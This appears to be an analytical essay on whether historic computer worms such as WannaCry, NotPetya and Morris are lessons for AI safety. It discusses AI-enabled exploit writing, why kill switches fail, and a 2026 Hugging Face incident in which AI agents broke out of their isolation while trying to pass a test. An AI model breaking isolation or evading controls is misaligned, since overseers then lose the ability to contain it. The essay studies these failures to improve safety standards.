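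Halstead and Righetti's main precedents are two worms from 2017. WannaCry encrypted people's files, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, damaged data around the world. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April, and both appeared within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment. They infer that writing the exploit is the hard part, because other people soon built destructive worms once they had the exploits.

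The evidence on motives comes from older worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security has since made this too difficult for most of them, but it probably hasn't made them less willing to try.

The number of people able to write an exploit strongly affects how often destructive worms appear. Suppose there are 20,000 moderately skilled hackers, and that each year one in 20,000 would release a destructive worm if they could. If none of them can write the exploit, they release no worms. If AI lets a quarter of them write it, one worm should appear about every four years. The willingness figure is invented, but the quarter matches a scenario in a survey GovAI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. GovAI asked respondents to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled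 25% of such hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work.

Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, a mix of security experts and forecasters with strong records. If the capability became widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. The default assumption was that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards.

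The tripling is a judgement about a hypothetical world, so the actual number of attacks in 2026 can't confirm or refute it. Respondents had also read an early version of the report, which makes their broad agreement with Halstead and Righetti weaker evidence. The median expert expected the capability to arrive in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti consider both dates too late, because Anthropic has since developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits. When they wrote, they did not think their threshold had been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

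The report uses past worms mainly as evidence about misuse, although some of its best material concerns control. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya was designed to limit its damage to Ukraine, but it spread further. Halstead and Righetti conclude that worse versions of the two worms could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They treat WannaCry as what Dillon calls a vulnerable near miss, not as a sign that the world can cope. Someone studying loss of control would also ask why NotPetya's limit failed.

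The report's scope excludes most of the worms that would help with that question. It leaves out worms that do damage only by flooding networks, as Welchia and the Morris worm mostly did, because recovery from them seems quicker and easier. It also concentrates on worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. These choices are sensible for an estimate of economic damage, but a small worm with an instructive failure gets less weight than a large one that worked as planned.

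In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have committed to managing catastrophic cyber risks from their models, according to GovAI, while Anthropic's 2026 policy does not include cyber risk. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion, so an attack the size of NotPetya would far exceed the first threshold but fall far below the second. GovAI notes that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking abilities would lead to harm, which suggests companies had mostly been testing for these abilities without publicly working out what past worms implied about them.

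Other writers on AI use old malware to make a point about removal, as *Personality self-replicators* does with Emotet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control so narrowly that there is little reason to look for precedents among worms. Some lessons from malware have therefore reached writing about AI, most easily those about break-ins and damage, which the security industry had recorded well under the label "malware".

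### Would a warning shot change minds?

People who worry about AI often hope for, or dread, a warning shot, meaning a visible failure serious enough to alarm people but early enough to leave time to act. Recognising one is important if governments respond well to such events, but relabelling old computer worms as warning shots will do little if they don't.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, is among the pessimists. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he points out that COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thinks a ban should have been relatively easy, because the research depends largely on public money and few people have a stake in it. AI has enormous commercial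 interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares therefore sees little reason to expect governments to do better with AI.

Soares argues that officials recognise the danger and still respond badly, as in the pandemic, which everyone knew was a pandemic. If so, a better label would make no difference. This differs from the claim that people will explain the event away.

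Soares has some sympathy for the reply that experts who favour such policies will hold more senior positions by the time AI causes a disaster. Commenters on the post raised other objections. One listed cases in which governments had acted, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and suggested that the response depends on factors such as whether the harm is sudden, whether it threatens decision-makers personally and whether a remedy already exists. Another, who had worked in Britain during the pandemic, had found policy surprisingly easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything on the list. That may be true, but it weakens the argument from COVID-19, because the conclusion then depends mostly on how hard AI is to control and only slightly on how governments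 react to disasters.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* puts more weight on preparation. Its author found ChatGPT a powerful warning because they had thought about AI for years and had already decided what such a system would mean. The essay adds that several warning shots have failed because even experts could not agree at the time on what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that one will come, since AI now seems less likely to go from apparently safe to catastrophic in one step, but it argues that hardly anyone is planning for ambiguous cases.

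*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that an unambiguous case would be a model that clearly acts to get around security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. A worm that follows fixed rules can't meet that standard, because its author's instructions explain everything it does. The Hugging Face break-in comes much closer, but it wasn't a clear attempt to escape, because the agents were still trying to pass a test.

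The aftermath partly supports both sides. OpenAI promised changes to training and security, METR asked for independent investigations of similar incidents, and California sued. All three responses refer directly to what the agents did, so it is reasonable to connect them with the event. But promises and a pending lawsuit fall well short of a new law. New York's governor signed the state's reporting law for frontier models months before the break-in, so it was not a response. The EU's new reporting duties for manufacturers, which began in September, came from an existing law.

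Changes in public opinion are even harder to attribute to the break-in. A poll taken in the autumn of 2026 would also reflect worries about jobs, deepfakes and a year of rapid AI progress. To isolate the break-in's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after July, and to know which respondents had heard of the event. Even then, a sharp rise in worry among those who had heard of it could simply mean that worried people follow AI news more closely.

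### The case against treating worms as AI evidence

Computer security has learned a great deal from worms without anybody calling them AI. That experience led to response teams, the case against "good" worms and legal procedures for deleting malware from strangers' computers. Security researchers had also kept lists of worms for decades, which allowed GovAI to estimate how many people would be willing to release one. An AI label might even have made those lists worse by encouraging people to argue over definitions instead of working on the attacks.

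Crude programs also lack what makes alignment difficult, so more worm incidents would not help researchers judge whether a capable system would conceal its aims.

Mislabeling incidents could also reduce trust. If a journalist discovers that 30 of the 42 "AI failures" in a database were ordinary malware, readers may stop believing the other 12 as well. The evidence that exaggeration has this effect is unclear. The study of the two hurricanes found hardly any loss of trust after a false alarm, but a forecaster doesn't look dishonest because a hurricane changed course, whereas people who padded a database would. AI researchers also have less credibility to lose, since some people already see their warnings as marketing.

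The near-miss experiments suggest a further danger if AI developers come to see worms as early AI failures. The world has survived every worm so far, usually with no lasting damage, so developers may conclude that such failures get cleaned up within days. They would be treating the record as evidence of resilience, even though luck played a part in it. For example, a researcher triggered WannaCry's kill switch by accident.

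These are good reasons not to count worms as AI incidents, but much weaker reasons for AI developers not to study them. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT treats accidents as failures to enforce limits on how a system behaves. On this view, an investigator asks what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and why it did not. The answer can include a broken valve, a tired operator or a fixed-rule program, and a component does not have to be intelligent to be part of it. Such an investigation does not settle the question about alignment. It also does not solve the practical problem of stopping a program, which developers will face whether or not its goals are the ones they intended.

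Even if engineers don't learn how kill switches fail from incident archives, whoever writes their design standards has to know, and a simple program whose code anyone can read is a good place to find out. *Safety-III* (2026), a paper on safety engineering, argues that industries have always put the main emphasis on preventing accidents, not on analysing them afterwards. If so, a kill switch in a design standard would do more good than a hundred well-labelled incidents, but those incidents could still help people write the standard.

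### Tagging events by mechanism

Recording the type of control failure separately from the type of technology is one way to keep the lessons without inflating the counts. The table does this for five events.

| Event | Limit that failed | Who could halt it? | Did a person order the harm? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC worm, around 1980 | Control over the worm's size | Its makers, with one signal | No | No |
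| Morris worm, 1988 | Check for other copies | Nobody centrally | The break-ins, but apparently not the overload | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | The fund's program had no limit on price | The exchange | The sale, but not the crash | Doubtful |
| PlugX, from 2020 | None built in | Whoever held the server's address, on machines that were online | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Isolation of the agents | OpenAI, once it knew | No | Yes |

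A developer who wants to know how limits on copying or activity fail could search the second column and find the first three events, none of which is clearly an AI incident. Someone studying unintended goals could search for AI systems that caused harm without being told to, and would find only the last event. A journalist counting AI incidents could use the final column and ignore the worms. All three could use the same record without anyone having to decide whether Morris's program was about AI.

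This would work only if editors applied the tags consistently, and raw agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two editors each tag 10% of records "nobody could halt it" and agree on 90% of all records. If they had assigned the tags at random at the same rate, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their agreement is therefore 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, or 44%. The conflicting labels on the AI Incident Database's record of the 1983 false alarm suggest that inconsistent tagging is a realistic worry.

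Selection would also remain a problem, because editors could never collect every worm. If they chose the most instructive ones, nobody could use the collection to estimate how often limits fail, so it would be more useful as a casebook than as a source of statistics. The AI Incident Database could link to the collection from related incidents without adding the worms as incidents, which would leave its rules and totals unchanged.

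The most useful fields would often be the hardest to fill in. Public reports on malware usually explain how it got in and what it stole, because other potential victims need to know. Fewer explain what limit its author intended or what ended the spread. Shoch and Hupp could describe both because they had built the worm and were willing to publish an account of losing control of it. Criminals seldom publish such accounts, and companies may be reluctant to.
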